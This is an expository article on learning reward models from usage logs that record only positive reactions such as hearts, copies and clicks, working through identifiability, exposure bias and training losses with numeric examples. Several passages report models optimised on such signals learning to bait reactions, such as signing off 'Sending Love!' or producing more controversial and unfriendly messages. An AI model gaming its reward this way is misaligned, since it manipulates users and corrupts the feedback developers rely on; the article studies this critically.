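# Learning reward models from logs that record only positive reactions

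## What usage logs record and why silence is ambiguous

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an output, such as a chatbot's answer, by estimating how much people will prefer it. People can't judge every answer a language model writes during training, so developers use the reward model's scores instead and adjust the language model until its answers score well.

Most reward models learn from judgements that people were asked to give. Others learn from usage logs, which record that someone pressed a heart, copied an answer, clicked a link or accepted a suggestion. These logs are large and cost little to collect, but they record only favourable reactions and leave a blank for everything else. A blank can come from someone who disliked the output, liked it but did not react, or never looked at it.

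### Training and using a reward model

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. In the first, people compare or rate answers, and developers fit a reward model that assigns a single score to an answer given its prompt. For comparisons, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at σ(s(A) − s(B)), where s is the score and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. For yes-or-no labels, the reward model is an ordinary classifier whose score is the estimated probability of a yes. Reward models trained on logs are mostly classifiers, since a log rarely shows one person choosing between two answers to the same question.

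In the second stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the goal as the highest expected score over the answers that the language model itself produces, often with a penalty for drifting from where it started:

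maximise E[r̂(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀), with x drawn from π

Here x is an answer together with its prompt, r̂ is the reward model, π is the language model in training, and π₀ is its starting version. KL measures how much π differs from π₀, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty is used because a reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones in its training data.

A reward model can also be useful without retraining the language model. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) at the chatbot company Chai Research had the language model draft several replies and sent the user the highest-scoring one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a language model against their reward model. They also proposed using the reward model to check a new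 version before release, by scoring its answers to a fixed set of prompts and holding it back if the average falls. All of these uses select for high scores, so they also select for answers that the reward model overrates.

### Why developers turn to logs

The most obvious reason is money. Irvine and colleagues point out that the standard method needs fluent contractors to rank tens of thousands of responses for each system, and that contractors may struggle to judge how engaging someone else would find a reply. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) spent $270 on crowdworkers for a small comparison that covered only one language model's answers to 30 prompts.

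*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) observes that the amount of annotated data grows with the labelling budget, while the number of conversations grows with use. The paper also tries to measure whether real users ask about a wider range of things. On a scale where higher means more varied, requests from WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, scored 0.865, well above one well-known annotated dataset (0.751) and slightly above another (0.848).

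Han and colleagues care most about whose preferences the training serves. Paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines, and people who use a chatbot at home may want something else. The complaint is fair, but using logs only partly addresses it, because the users who react are also a selected group.

Users usually don't answer when asked for feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers using an internal coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Over nine weeks, they used the buttons on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues attribute this to developers having no motive to interrupt their work. Chang and colleagues cite a figure of 1–3% from earlier research, but it counts users who give feedback rather than turns, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. They also cite a finding that frequent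 requests for ratings can make people less satisfied.

### What counts as a signal

Users give explicit ratings when they are asked for them. Chai requests a rating of one to four stars on 5% of its chatbots' responses, so most unrated responses lack a rating because Chai didn't request one.

With a two-sided signal, users can choose to give either a positive or a negative reaction, such as thumbs up or thumbs down, accept or reject. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, 75.7% of 42,857 thumbs ratings sampled from October 2024 were positive, and the share in November was 73.4%. These percentages cover only conversations that users chose to rate, and *Who's in Charge?* cautions that those may differ systematically from ordinary ones. A two-sided signal supplies real negatives, which are very useful, but it still doesn't show what users thought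 of the conversations they left unrated.

Hearts, copies, shares and clicks are positive-only signals, meaning that users have no opposite action for marking a bad answer. Most of these are implicit feedback, which is ordinary use that developers treat as evidence of preference although they didn't ask for a judgement. The heart is a borderline case because people press it deliberately to express something. Han and colleagues still count it as implicit, and for training, the lack of a negative counterpart matters more than whether the signal is called implicit.

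The same button can produce different kinds of log. A code editor that stores both accepted and dismissed suggestions produces a two-sided log, while one that stores only acceptances produces a positive-only log. This distinction rarely comes up in chat because, as Nam and colleagues note, users there don't necessarily accept anything. Some signals are negative-only. Chai's users can regenerate a reply, and Irvine and colleagues tried labelling every regenerated reply as bad and every other reply as good. This labelling has the same problem in reverse, because it treats silence as approval.

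### Two blanks

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the log shows no heart or copy for its six-paragraph answer. Suppose also that a news app recommends a story headlined "Rail strike called off", and the log shows no click. Neither log shows why there was no recorded reaction.

Perhaps nobody saw the output. The headline may have sat below the edge of the screen. The chatbot's answer did appear, but the user may not have read it. Chang and colleagues used webcams to track the gaze of 59 paid workers while they questioned chatbots about topics they had picked. On average, attention fell on the early part of an answer, and people spent more of their time near the start when answers were longer. Some barely read the answer. The workers had been told to spend at least 90 seconds on a conversation, and the researchers had already dropped 24 workers after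 checking how much text they had looked at and how well they could summarise it. Ordinary users, with no such instructions, plausibly skip more. The person with the jumper may never have reached the useful advice about cold water if it was in the fifth paragraph.

The person may have read the output and disliked it, for example because the advice was wrong for wool or because they have no interest in trains. A developer could safely treat silence as a negative example only in this case.

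The person may also have liked it and had no reason to react. Many people never press hearts. Whether they copy a response depends on the task. Wang and colleagues illustrate this by contrasting factual questions, where a satisfied user may well paste the answer into a document, with open-ended conversation, where even pleased users rarely copy anything, though they did not measure the difference. A reader who would have opened the rail story may not have done so because they were getting off the bus.

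Sometimes a user only needs to read the output. A commuter who reads "Rail strike called off" knows all she wanted to know. The person with the jumper learns to use cold water, closes the window and goes to the sink. These users are silent because the output was good, but a common labelling rule would count their silence against it. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested a version that marks a chatbot's message as bad if the user sends nothing after it, and Irvine and colleagues tried the same rule at Chai. The rule makes some sense for a companion chatbot, which is meant to keep users talking. Even there it is unreliable, because Han and colleagues noticed that Meta's users often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, so the rule would mark some of the best-liked messages as bad.

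Finally, the user may have reacted in a way the log did not record. A log that counts presses of a copy button misses text that someone selected with the mouse, photographed or read aloud to someone else. The commuter may have opened the rail story later from a search engine.

Recommender systems have had this problem for much longer. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a television recommender from viewing records alone, and listed "no negative feedback" first among the difficulties. A viewer who skipped a show might have disliked it, not known about it, or been out that evening. They argue against discarding the shows a viewer didn't watch, because that would leave only the positives, and most of the evidence of dislike is in the unwatched shows.

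### Preference, reaction rate and what the log shows

A little notation separates these causes. Let r(x) be the preference for output x: the probability that the user likes it, or would like it on reading it. Liking is a fact about the user, and a user can be happy with a subtly wrong answer. Let t(x) be the reaction rate: the probability that x, if liked, receives the recorded positive reaction. Let p(x) be the share of times that x gets the reaction in the log. If disliked outputs never receive it, then

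p(x) = r(x) t(x)

The probability t(x) covers every cause of silence except dislike. For a liked output, it is the chance that the user sees the output, times the chance that a user who sees it reacts, times the chance that the log records the reaction. Low exposure, a habit of not reacting, little need to react and faulty logging all lower t(x).

Suppose users like a factual answer with probability r = 0.6 and copy it with probability t = 0.5 when they like it, so they copy it 30% of the time. For a consoling reply to someone who has had a bad day, r = 0.9 and t = 0.05, so users copy it 4.5% of the time. Ranking the two by copies would put the factual answer far ahead, although users like the consoling reply more. Among outputs with no reaction, the share that users liked is r(1 − t)/(1 − rt), or about 43% for the factual answer and 90% for the consoling reply. Silence is therefore weak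 evidence that users disliked the factual answer, and almost no evidence about whether they liked the consoling reply. The log gives only the product p(x) = r(x)t(x), and without further assumptions, no amount of data can separate r(x) from t(x).

The formula also depends on disliked outputs never getting the positive reaction, but they often do. People tap the wrong button on small screens. Hu and colleagues mention the viewer asleep in front of the television and the shopper buying a gift she would not want herself. Someone may copy a bad answer to show a colleague how bad it is. Politeness may be another cause. Nam and colleagues build on a theory from the 1990s that people unconsciously apply social norms to computers, and a person who thanks a machine for a good answer may well thank it for a useless one.

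To allow for this, let f(x) be the chance that a disliked output gets the reaction anyway. Then

p(x) = r(x) t(x) + (1 − r(x)) f(x)

Even when f is small, the extra term often matters, because t(x) can be tiny too (at Meta, about one message in a thousand received a heart). With r = 0.1, t = 0.05 and f = 0.01, users who liked the output contribute 0.005 to p and users who disliked it contribute 0.009, so nearly two thirds of the positive reactions would come from users who disliked the output.

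### How a system shapes its own log

Both r and t depend on the system that produces the outputs, as well as on the users and the outputs themselves. That system can influence the log in three separate ways.

The system that chose what people saw in a given log is called the logging policy. Its choices affect which items get clicks. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) explains that items a system recommends often get more clicks even from users with no great interest in them. A chatbot's log is narrower still, because it contains only the answers the chatbot wrote and can't show how people would have reacted to others.

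Optimizing for reactions can make people react more readily, which raises t(x) without changing r(x). Han and colleagues found that when they optimized too strongly for hearts, the language model began ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Such a goodbye invites a heart regardless of what came before it. Pang and colleagues had a chatbot draft 20 candidate messages and pick the one most likely to get a reply. The share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, while human judges liked the results no better than the original chatbot's. The researchers suggest that these messages may provoke users into answering once more, which is plausible but untested, since no live user saw them.

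The third way is through changes in the users. A system can change what people want, which changes r(x) itself. Someone who has used an effusive assistant for a year may start to find plain answers cold. People can also change how they act in order to steer the system. Someone who enjoys gossip but doesn't want a feed full of it may avoid clicking on it, and someone else may press hearts on dull but worthy articles in the hope of becoming the sort of reader who likes them. Both use their clicks, or the lack of them, to instruct the system rather than to report what they like. Jin and colleagues predict a milder change, that people will give more written feedback once they know that models learn from it, but they have no data on this.

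These effects compound when a company retrains on the new log. Companies have wanted to do this from early on. For example, Irvine and colleagues planned to alternate between updating the language model and the reward model, each time using the latest conversations.

### From television listings to chatbots

Researchers knew by the 1990s that missing votes were a problem. *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, a 1998 conference paper posted online in 2013, distinguished explicit votes from implicit ones, warned against assuming that votes are missing at random, and showed that better assumptions about missing votes could improve predictions.

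*One-Class Collaborative Filtering* (2008) gave the problem its name. In its example, a user who has not bookmarked a web page may be uninterested in it or may never have come across it. The paper proposed either treating all missing reactions as negatives but giving them less weight, or treating only a sample of them as negatives. Hu and colleagues took an approach like the first in the same year, counting an unwatched show as weak evidence of dislike and a repeatedly watched one as strong evidence of liking.

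Later work tried to model why a reaction was missing. Paquet and Koenigstein (2013), in *One-class Collaborative Filtering with Random Graphs*, built a recommender for Microsoft's Xbox Live that estimated whether a user disliked an item or had never considered it. Saito and colleagues modeled the probability of a click as the probability of exposure times the probability that the item is relevant to the user. They showed that uniform weights like those used in 2008 give a biased estimate of relevance whenever exposure varies between items.

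Chatbot developers began using such logs in 2023. Irvine and colleagues drew on 50 million partial conversations from Chai, and a few months later Pang and colleagues used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a public chatbot run by Meta. Both groups converted user behaviour directly into good and bad labels, with no separate term for how likely a satisfied user was to react. Wang and colleagues added that term in 2026. Their equation for a copied answer multiplies preference by the user's readiness to act. It has the same form as the equation for clicks, with readiness to act replacing exposure.

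Estimating p(x) is harder for a chatbot than for a recommender. A recommender can show the same film to thousands of viewers and count how many react. A chatbot typically writes an answer once, for one person, so the log holds at most one reaction to it. Any estimate of p(x) therefore has to use data from similar answers, even before any attempt to split it into r(x) and t(x).

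## Theory: what a log of positives can reveal about preference

A log gives only the product p(x) = r(x)t(x), so separating preference from reaction rate requires an assumption from outside the log. The available assumptions differ in how much of r(x) they let us recover and in how easily they fail.

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose a chatbot answers factual questions and also makes conversation, and its log records when users copy a reply. Users like 60% of the factual answers and copy half of the ones they like, so the log shows copies for 30% of all factual answers. They like 90% of the chat replies but copy only 2% of the ones they like, so the log shows copies for 1.8% of all chat replies.

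Now imagine a different public that copies everything it likes and is much harder to please.

| Users | Output | Liked, r | Copied if liked, t | Copied, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy selectively | Factual answers | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Copy selectively | Chat replies | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Copy all they like | Factual answers | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Copy all they like | Chat replies | 1.8% | 100% | 1.8% |

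The two publics produce identical logs, so a reward model trained to predict copies would learn the same scores from either. Yet the selective copiers think conversation is the best thing the chatbot does, while almost none of the others can stand it. Collecting more copies won't distinguish them, because both publics would keep copying at the same rates.

These numbers are only one example. For any log, every r(x) that is at least as large as p(x) produces the same log when t(x) = p(x)/r(x). *Positive-unlabelled learning* is the branch of machine learning that deals with this kind of data. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field by Bekker and Davis, concludes that learning requires assumptions about how positives get their labels, how positives and negatives differ, or both.

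The log does set limits. A reaction rate can't exceed 1, so r(x)t(x) can't exceed r(x), and therefore

p(x) ≤ r(x) ≤ 1

Users like at least 30% of the factual answers and at least 1.8% of the chat replies. Every value in these ranges is possible, so no analysis of the same log could narrow them. Because every range extends to 100%, the bounds alone can never show that users like one output more than another.

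Outside knowledge of t(x) narrows these ranges. Suppose interviews suggested that satisfied users copy between 40% and 60% of factual answers and between 1% and 4% of chat replies. Then r would lie between 50% and 75% for factual answers and between 45% and 100% for chat replies. These ranges still overlap, so we still couldn't tell which r is higher.

The lower bound also assumes that disliked outputs never get the reaction. If they get it with probability up to f, the bound drops to (p − f)/(1 − f), or to zero if f is larger than p. Hearts at Meta are so rare that one accidental or polite heart per thousand disliked messages would reduce the bound to zero.

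How much developers need to know about r(x) depends on the use. To send the best of several drafts, they only need the *order*, which is which draft users like more. For some uses they need the *ratio*, which is how many times more users like one draft than another. To decide whether a system is good enough to release, they need the *level*, which is the actual share of users who like its outputs.

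### A constant reaction rate

The simplest assumption is that users react to the same fraction c of everything they like, whatever it is. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, call this "selected completely at random". If t(x) = c for every output, then p(x) = c · r(x), and so

r(x) = p(x)/c

The proof takes one line, but Elkan and Noto report that nobody had published the result before, even though earlier papers had relied on the assumption behind it. The result is the best defence of the crude practice of training a classifier with every silence marked as a negative. Such a classifier estimates p(x), which equals c times r(x) if the reaction rate c is constant. The log therefore gives the order of the r(x) values and the ratios between them, and a developer who only wants to rank outputs doesn't need to know c.

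The level does require c, which is hard to get from the log. If 15% of outputs receive a reaction, users may like 60% of all outputs and react to a quarter of the ones they like, or like 30% and react to half. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows algebraically that moving any fixed fraction of the positives to the negatives, and raising the labelling rate to match, leaves the data unchanged. To rule out this ambiguity, researchers usually assume that some examples are certain to be positive. In a usage log, these would be outputs that every user likes, with r(x) = 1 and p(x) = c, so the highest reaction share in the log would equal c.

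*Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) points out that this assumption fails when every example has some real chance of being negative. That seems to be the normal case with preferences. A correct answer to a simple sum may be an exception, but people have no reason to copy "4", so the outputs that come closest to pleasing everyone may have a different reaction rate from the rest.

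Elkan and Noto's preferred estimate of c also needs examples that are certain to be positive. They average the classifier's output over the labelled examples, arguing that each one is a positive and so its p(x) must equal c. For preference, a copy shows that one user liked the answer, and this argument confuses that with r(x), the probability that users in general would like it.

A small example shows the size of the error. Suppose c is 0.5, and 60% of users like each output in one half of the log while 20% like each output in the other half. The reaction shares are then 30% and 10%, so three quarters of the reactions fall on the better half. The average of p(x) over outputs with a reaction is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.25, half the true value of c. Dividing the reaction shares by 0.25 gives preferences of 120% and 40%. Using the highest share in the log as the estimate of c gives c =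 0.30, and preferences of 100% and 33%. Both methods keep the three-to-one ratio, but the first doubles the true preferences and the second overstates them by about two thirds.

The method worked well on the data it was designed for. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, Elkan and Noto labelled 20% of the positives and estimated that fraction, c, at 0.1928 from only 20 labelled examples. Their practical aim was to find proteins missing from a specialised database. Whether a protein belongs there depends only on the protein, whereas whether an answer is good enough to please its reader also depends on the reader.

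A wrong value of c distorts only the level of the preference estimates, but if t(x) varies, their order can also be wrong. For the selective copiers, assuming a constant rate makes factual answers appear about 17 times as popular as chat replies, although users like the chat replies 1.5 times as much.

This mistake can't be detected from the log alone, because any log is consistent with a constant reaction rate. One can always assume that everyone copies everything they like, so that r(x) equals p(x). *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) sets out to test the assumption of a constant rate, using the fact that when it holds, the labelled positives have the same mix of features as all positives. Such a test needs some idea, independent of the log, of what all the positives look like.

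### A known share of liked outputs

If the reaction rate c is constant, a developer can find it by surveying a random sample of users to learn what share of the chatbot's outputs they like. The share of outputs that get a reaction equals c times the share that users like. If users like 60% of outputs and the log shows reactions to 15%, then c = 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, and r(x) = p(x)/c for each output x.

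The developer also has to know the overall reaction share, which is easy to lose. Elkan and Noto distinguish a single random sample containing both labelled and unlabelled examples from two samples drawn separately, one of positives and one of everything. With separate samples, the developer cannot work out the share of positives, even if the reaction rate is constant. A company has this problem if it keeps every hearted message and a background sample of its traffic but doesn't record what fraction of the traffic it kept. It can still see which kinds of message get relatively more hearts, but not how often any kind gets one.

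If the reaction rate isn't constant, the survey result is a single equation with many unknowns, but it can still reveal that the rate varies. Suppose the selective copiers' log is half factual answers and half chat replies. They copy 15.9% of all outputs and like 75%, so the constant-rate formula gives c = 0.212, which implies that 142% of users like the factual answers and 8% like the chat replies. A preference above 100% is impossible, so the developer learns that t must differ between outputs, though some violations will be less obvious.

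Surveying each kind of output separately would work better. If the developer knows that users like 60% of factual answers and 90% of chat replies, they can recover the reaction rates for each, 50% and 2% respectively. The constant-rate assumption then only has to hold within each kind. But this relies on honest answers from a representative group, and the people who fill in surveys may resemble the people who press hearts. The results also go out of date, since the share of answers people liked from last year's chatbot is a poor guide to the share they like from the new one.

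### Reaction rates that depend on position

A weaker assumption lets t vary, but only with factors unrelated to the output's quality. The standard example is position on a page. People look at the top result more often than the fifth, whatever the results are, so the click probability for item x in position k is r(x) · o(k), where o(k) is the probability that people look at position k. For now, this ignores people who look at an item and like it but don't click.

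When o(k) is known, the correction is to divide by it. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes the general version, in which any known labelling probability can replace the constant c. The correction then gives the level of r(x), not just the order. When the labelling probability is unknown, the paper calls the problem ill-defined, for the reason the two worlds illustrate.

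The effect of position can be measured because the same item can appear in more than one position. If 8% of users click a headline at the top of the page and 4% click it lower down, users look at the lower position half as often, however good the headline is. That ratio can then be used to correct the click rates of other items.

*Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) gives an example in which this only partly works. A search engine shows four items in two orders. Items A and B swap positions 1 and 2, and C and D swap positions 3 and 4.

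| Item | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 72% | | |
| B | 80% | 64% | | |
| C | | | 40% | 10% |
| D | | | 20% | 5% |

If everyone looks at position 1, then A's relevance is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, and the click rates of both items imply that 80% of users look at position 2. C is twice as relevant as D, and users look at position 3 four times as often as position 4. But the click rates would be the same whether C had relevance 1.0 in a position that 40% of users look at or relevance 0.5 in one that 80% look at. C is the best of the four items in the first case and well behind A and B in the second. Showing either C or D in position 1 or 2, often enough to measure its click rate there, would determine the relevance of both.

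Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiability Matters*, turned this into a general test. They draw a graph with one node for each *bias factor*, which is a value of whatever affects the chance that people look at an item, such as a particular position. They connect two nodes with a line if some item appeared under both. They prove that the log determines relevance up to a common scale if and only if the graph is connected, meaning that a path links any two nodes.

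Suppose two explanations, r · o and r′ · o′, fit the same clicks. If an item x appeared under both factor s and factor k, then o′(s)/o(s) and o′(k)/o(k) both equal r(x)/r′(x), so they equal each other. Applying this along each edge shows that the ratio is the same throughout a connected graph, so the two explanations differ only by one overall scale. If the graph has separate pieces, one can double every relevance in only one piece and halve the corresponding chances of looking, as long as no probability goes above 1. This changes how relevance compares between pieces without changing the clicks. Oosterhuis's four items form a graph with two pieces, {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

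A connected graph therefore determines order and ratios, but finding the absolute level requires one more fact or assumption, such as that everyone looks at the top position.

Real logs can fail the test. Chen and colleagues applied it to TianGong-ST, a large dataset of web searches. With position as the only bias factor, the graph was connected because the search engine had sometimes answered a repeated query with the results in a different order. When they also counted the type of each result, there were 20,704 bias factors and the graph split into 2,900 pieces. Adding more influences makes a model of attention more realistic, but it also makes the log less likely to determine relevance. If every item has its own bias factor, a model can rate everything as perfectly relevant and attribute all differences in clicks to attention.

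A model can fit the clicks well even when its relevance estimates are wrong. In a simulation with a graph in two disconnected pieces, Chen and colleagues found that three standard methods predicted click rates almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates correlated with true relevance at only 0.58 to 0.83.

They propose two repairs. A developer can connect two pieces of the graph by moving an item from a position in one to a position in the other. Connecting the whole graph takes one fewer move than there are pieces. Alternatively, the developer can assume that two similar bias factors have the same effect, for instance that people look at positions 3 and 4 equally often. Merging factors needs no new data, but it introduces an error that grows with the true difference between their effects.

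Chat logs fit this scheme badly. A chatbot's answer has no position on a page, and the reaction rate varies mostly with the kind of request. If the kind of request is the bias factor, the graph is disconnected, because a chatbot doesn't give a factual answer to someone who wants consoling, and so there are no shared items. The log may support comparisons among factual answers and among consoling replies, but it leaves the scale between the two groups undetermined, which is what made the two worlds possible. Moving an answer to another kind of request can't fix this, since the answer would make no sense there. The remaining options are to merge kinds of request, which here means assuming that users copy recipes about as readily as facts, or to ask people.

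### Randomising exposure

In an ordinary log, items that the system rates highly get the good positions, so quality and attention are correlated and the graph can easily become disconnected. If the system places items at random, every item eventually appears in every position. With enough clicks, the developer can then recover the order and ratios of item quality with respect to exposure. If the developer also knows how often users look at each position, dividing by that frequency removes the effect of exposure completely.

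Once randomisation has corrected for exposure, the rate of positive reactions is preference times the chance that a user reacts to an item she has seen and likes. Randomisation doesn't correct for that second factor. For example, a commuter who learns all she needs from the headline "Rail strike called off" won't click on it in any position. In chat, exposure is the smaller part of the problem because the user nearly always receives the answer.

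Randomising the reaction rate t(x) does not reduce the uncertainty about r(x). Suppose a developer shows some users a larger copy button and copying doubles. Copying would double whether users liked 30% of the answers or 60%, so the experiment measures only the button's effect on copying. To learn r(x), the developer would have to set t(x) to a known value by requiring every user to rate the answers, and the data would then no longer be a log of ordinary use.

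Chen and colleagues mention that randomisation also risks putting irrelevant documents at the top of people's search results, which is why they look for the smallest number of swaps. Even when a system randomises what it displays, it cannot randomise how far people read.

### When people see what they already like

Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System*, show that the usual formula for clicks, exposure times relevance, contains a hidden assumption. A click requires that the user saw the item and found it relevant, so by the rules of probability

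P(click | x) = P(seen | x) · P(relevant | seen, x)

Deriving the usual formula requires replacing P(relevant | seen, x) with P(relevant | x). This is valid only if seeing an item and liking it are independent given the recorded features x. Xu and colleagues consider this rarely true, or at least impossible to check, unless x includes everything that affects both. Saito and colleagues, whose recommender depends on the assumption, state it in a footnote and compare it to the standard requirement in causal inference that no hidden factor affects both treatment and outcome.

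In the rail story example, suppose half of a news app's readers are commuters, but the app doesn't know which half. Commuters look for travel news, so 90% of them notice the headline, and 80% would like the story. Of the other readers, 30% notice it and 20% would like it. Overall, 60% notice it and 50% would like it, so the usual formula multiplies these rates and predicts that 30% will click. If everyone who notices the story and would like it clicks, the actual figure is 39%, because commuters are more likely both to notice the story and to like it. Dividing 39% by the 60% exposure rate gives an estimated preference of 65%, when the true figure is 50%. The exposure rate is already exact, so measuring it better would not correct this error.

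The identity p(x) = r(x)t(x) still holds because t(x) is defined as the reaction rate among users who like the output. In the example, t is 78%, and the error comes from using the general exposure rate of 60% instead.

This happens in chat too. People read on when they like what they have read so far, so whether they reach the end of an answer depends partly on whether they like it. People who are fond of a chatbot may enjoy its answers more and also press hearts more freely. If developers estimate readiness to act across users in general, Wang and colleagues' equation for copied answers requires the same kind of independence.

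Recommender researchers also have to work with public datasets that rarely record what the system showed. Xu and colleagues argue that nobody can reconstruct the exposure mechanism from the feedback alone, so they train against the worst exposure mechanism within a plausible range. Companies have display records for their own products, but they can't tell from those records who was looking.

### What averaging clicks can correct

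The corrections described so far assume that p(x) is proportional to r(x) once t is fixed. Oosterhuis asked how far this assumption can be relaxed. He considers any estimator that assigns one value to a click and another to a non-click, lets both values depend on how the item was displayed, and averages them. Nearly all counterfactual methods for learning from clicks take this form, including those that divide by an exposure rate.

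If the credit is a for a click and b for no click, the average tends to

a · p + b · (1 − p) = b + (a − b) · p

For this to equal r, p must be an affine function of r, meaning a constant plus a multiple of r. When the display varies, the corrected values need only be right on average. No choice of credits can make the estimator unbiased for behaviour that doesn't fit this form.

Even when some reactions are accidental, a developer can recover the share of users who like an output, r, if two probabilities are known. If users react to liked outputs with probability t and to disliked ones with probability f, then the probability of a reaction is p = f + (t − f) · r, which is linear in r. With t = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the right credits are 2.25 for a reaction and −0.25 for silence. An output that 60% of users like gets a reaction 34% of the time, so its average credit is 0.34 × 2.25 − 0.66 × 0.25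 = 0.6. The previous sections give little reason to expect that the developer will know t and f.

When a user chooses among several options, the click rate is no longer linear in relevance. Suppose a user looks over all the results and clicks one, with probabilities proportional to relevance, and the competing results have a combined relevance of 0.01. An item of relevance 0.01 then gets half the clicks, one of relevance 0.1 gets 91%, and one of relevance 1 gets 99%. The relationship stays linear if the user instead goes down the list and stops at the first good result, because the chance of reaching an item depends only on the items above it. A chatbot that offers two drafts side by side and logs which one the user copies is closer to the first case.

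Oosterhuis also proves that the slope and the constant must not depend on the item's own relevance. If they did, one would have to know the relevance to estimate it. This restriction seems serious for hearts, since people plausibly save them for answers that delighted them. If the users who like a more widely liked answer are also more likely to react to it, say with t = r, then p = r². Answers that 60% and 90% of users like would get hearts 36% and 81% of the time. The order stays the same, but the ratio grows from 1.5 to 2.25, and no pair of credits turns r² back into r for every output.

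The theorem doesn't cover methods that fit preference and attention together in one model. Oosterhuis found no comparable limit on what these methods can correct, but he found no general guarantee either. They recover the true relevances only if, with unlimited data, no other relevances would fit as well. His four items fail that condition under a very simple model.

### Comparing two answers to one prompt

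For training a chatbot there is a more hopeful route. A chatbot never has to choose between a factual answer and a consoling reply, only between possible answers to the prompt in front of it. Suppose the reaction rate depends on the prompt q and not on the answer. Then for two answers a and b,

p(q, a)/p(q, b) = r(q, a)t(q)/(r(q, b)t(q)) = r(q, a)/r(q, b)

and the unknown t(q) cancels. Order and ratio within each prompt come from the log, whatever the differences between prompts. This asks for much less than a constant reaction rate, and the selective copiers satisfy it if they copy factual answers at one rate and chat replies at another.

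Each user normally receives one answer, so p(q, a) and p(q, b) come from different people, and comparing them is fair only if users were assigned answers at random. Few prompts recur word for word, so the comparison also has to rely on similar prompts.

Cancelling also doesn't make training equally strong on every kind of prompt. The exact solution of the training objective in the previous section, with drift penalty β, multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the score is p, β is 0.1, and each prompt has one answer that 90% of users like and another that 50% like. On factual questions, with t = 0.5, the scores differ by 0.2, and training multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 7.4. On chat prompts, with t = 0.02, the scores differ by 0.008, and the odds rise by only about 8%. The reward model ranks both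 pairs correctly, but training barely improves the chatbot's conversation, because users rarely react to the chat answers they like.

The assumption itself fails whenever the wording of an answer affects how readily people react. Someone who asks how to word a complaint might like a finished letter and a good explanation of what to include equally, but copy only the letter. A hypothetical pair of replies to a lonely user shows the same problem. Users like the plain reply 80% of the time and give it a heart in 2% of those cases, so it gets a heart 1.6% of the time. The other reply is less helpful but ends with an affectionate goodbye. Users like it 60% of the time and give it a heart in 5% of those cases, so it gets a heart 3% of the time. The worse reply therefore gets hearts at almost twice the rate of the better one, and t no longer cancels because it depends on the answer.

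This problem can be small in the original log and grow large after training. If few of the logged replies end with a goodbye, t may be nearly the same across answers to most prompts, so comparisons within a prompt will usually be right. Training then favors answers with a high p, which can come from a higher r or a higher t. In Han and colleagues' model, which began signing off with "Sending Love!", training had raised t.

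## Theory: training objectives for logs without negatives

The training objective, or loss, is a formula that measures how badly the reward model's scores fit the log. Training adjusts the model to minimize the loss. Objectives for positive-only logs differ mainly in how they count an output that got no reaction, which depends on what the developer assumes the lack of a reaction means.

A small log makes the training objectives easy to compare. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 jokes and gives 1,000 recipes, and the log records which ones users copy. Users like 800 of the jokes and copy a quarter of those. They like 600 of the recipes and copy half of those. The log therefore holds 200 copied jokes and 300 copied recipes. A reward model that measured preference would score jokes at 0.8 and recipes at 0.6. For simplicity, assume the model gives all jokes one score and all recipes another.

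### Silence as a no

The simplest approach labels every reaction 1 and every silence 0, then fits an ordinary classifier. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, averaged over the log:

−[y log s(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − s(x))]

Here y is the label and s(x) is the model's score, between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the score is close to the label, and it grows without limit as the score approaches the wrong label.

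Each training step moves an output's score towards its label by an amount proportional to the gap between them. If jokes start at 0.5, the gap is 0.5 for every joke, so the 800 jokes that weren't copied lower the score more than the 200 copied jokes raise it. The score falls until the two effects balance, when 200(1 − s) = 800s, which gives s = 0.2. The score for recipes settles at 0.3 in the same way.

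These scores are the copy rates p(x). They rank recipes above jokes, although users like the jokes more. Users liked 600 of the 800 jokes they didn't copy, so three quarters of the "no" labels on jokes are false. The order would be right if users copied the jokes they like as readily as the recipes they like. Han and colleagues' model of heart reactions at Meta is a classifier of this kind.

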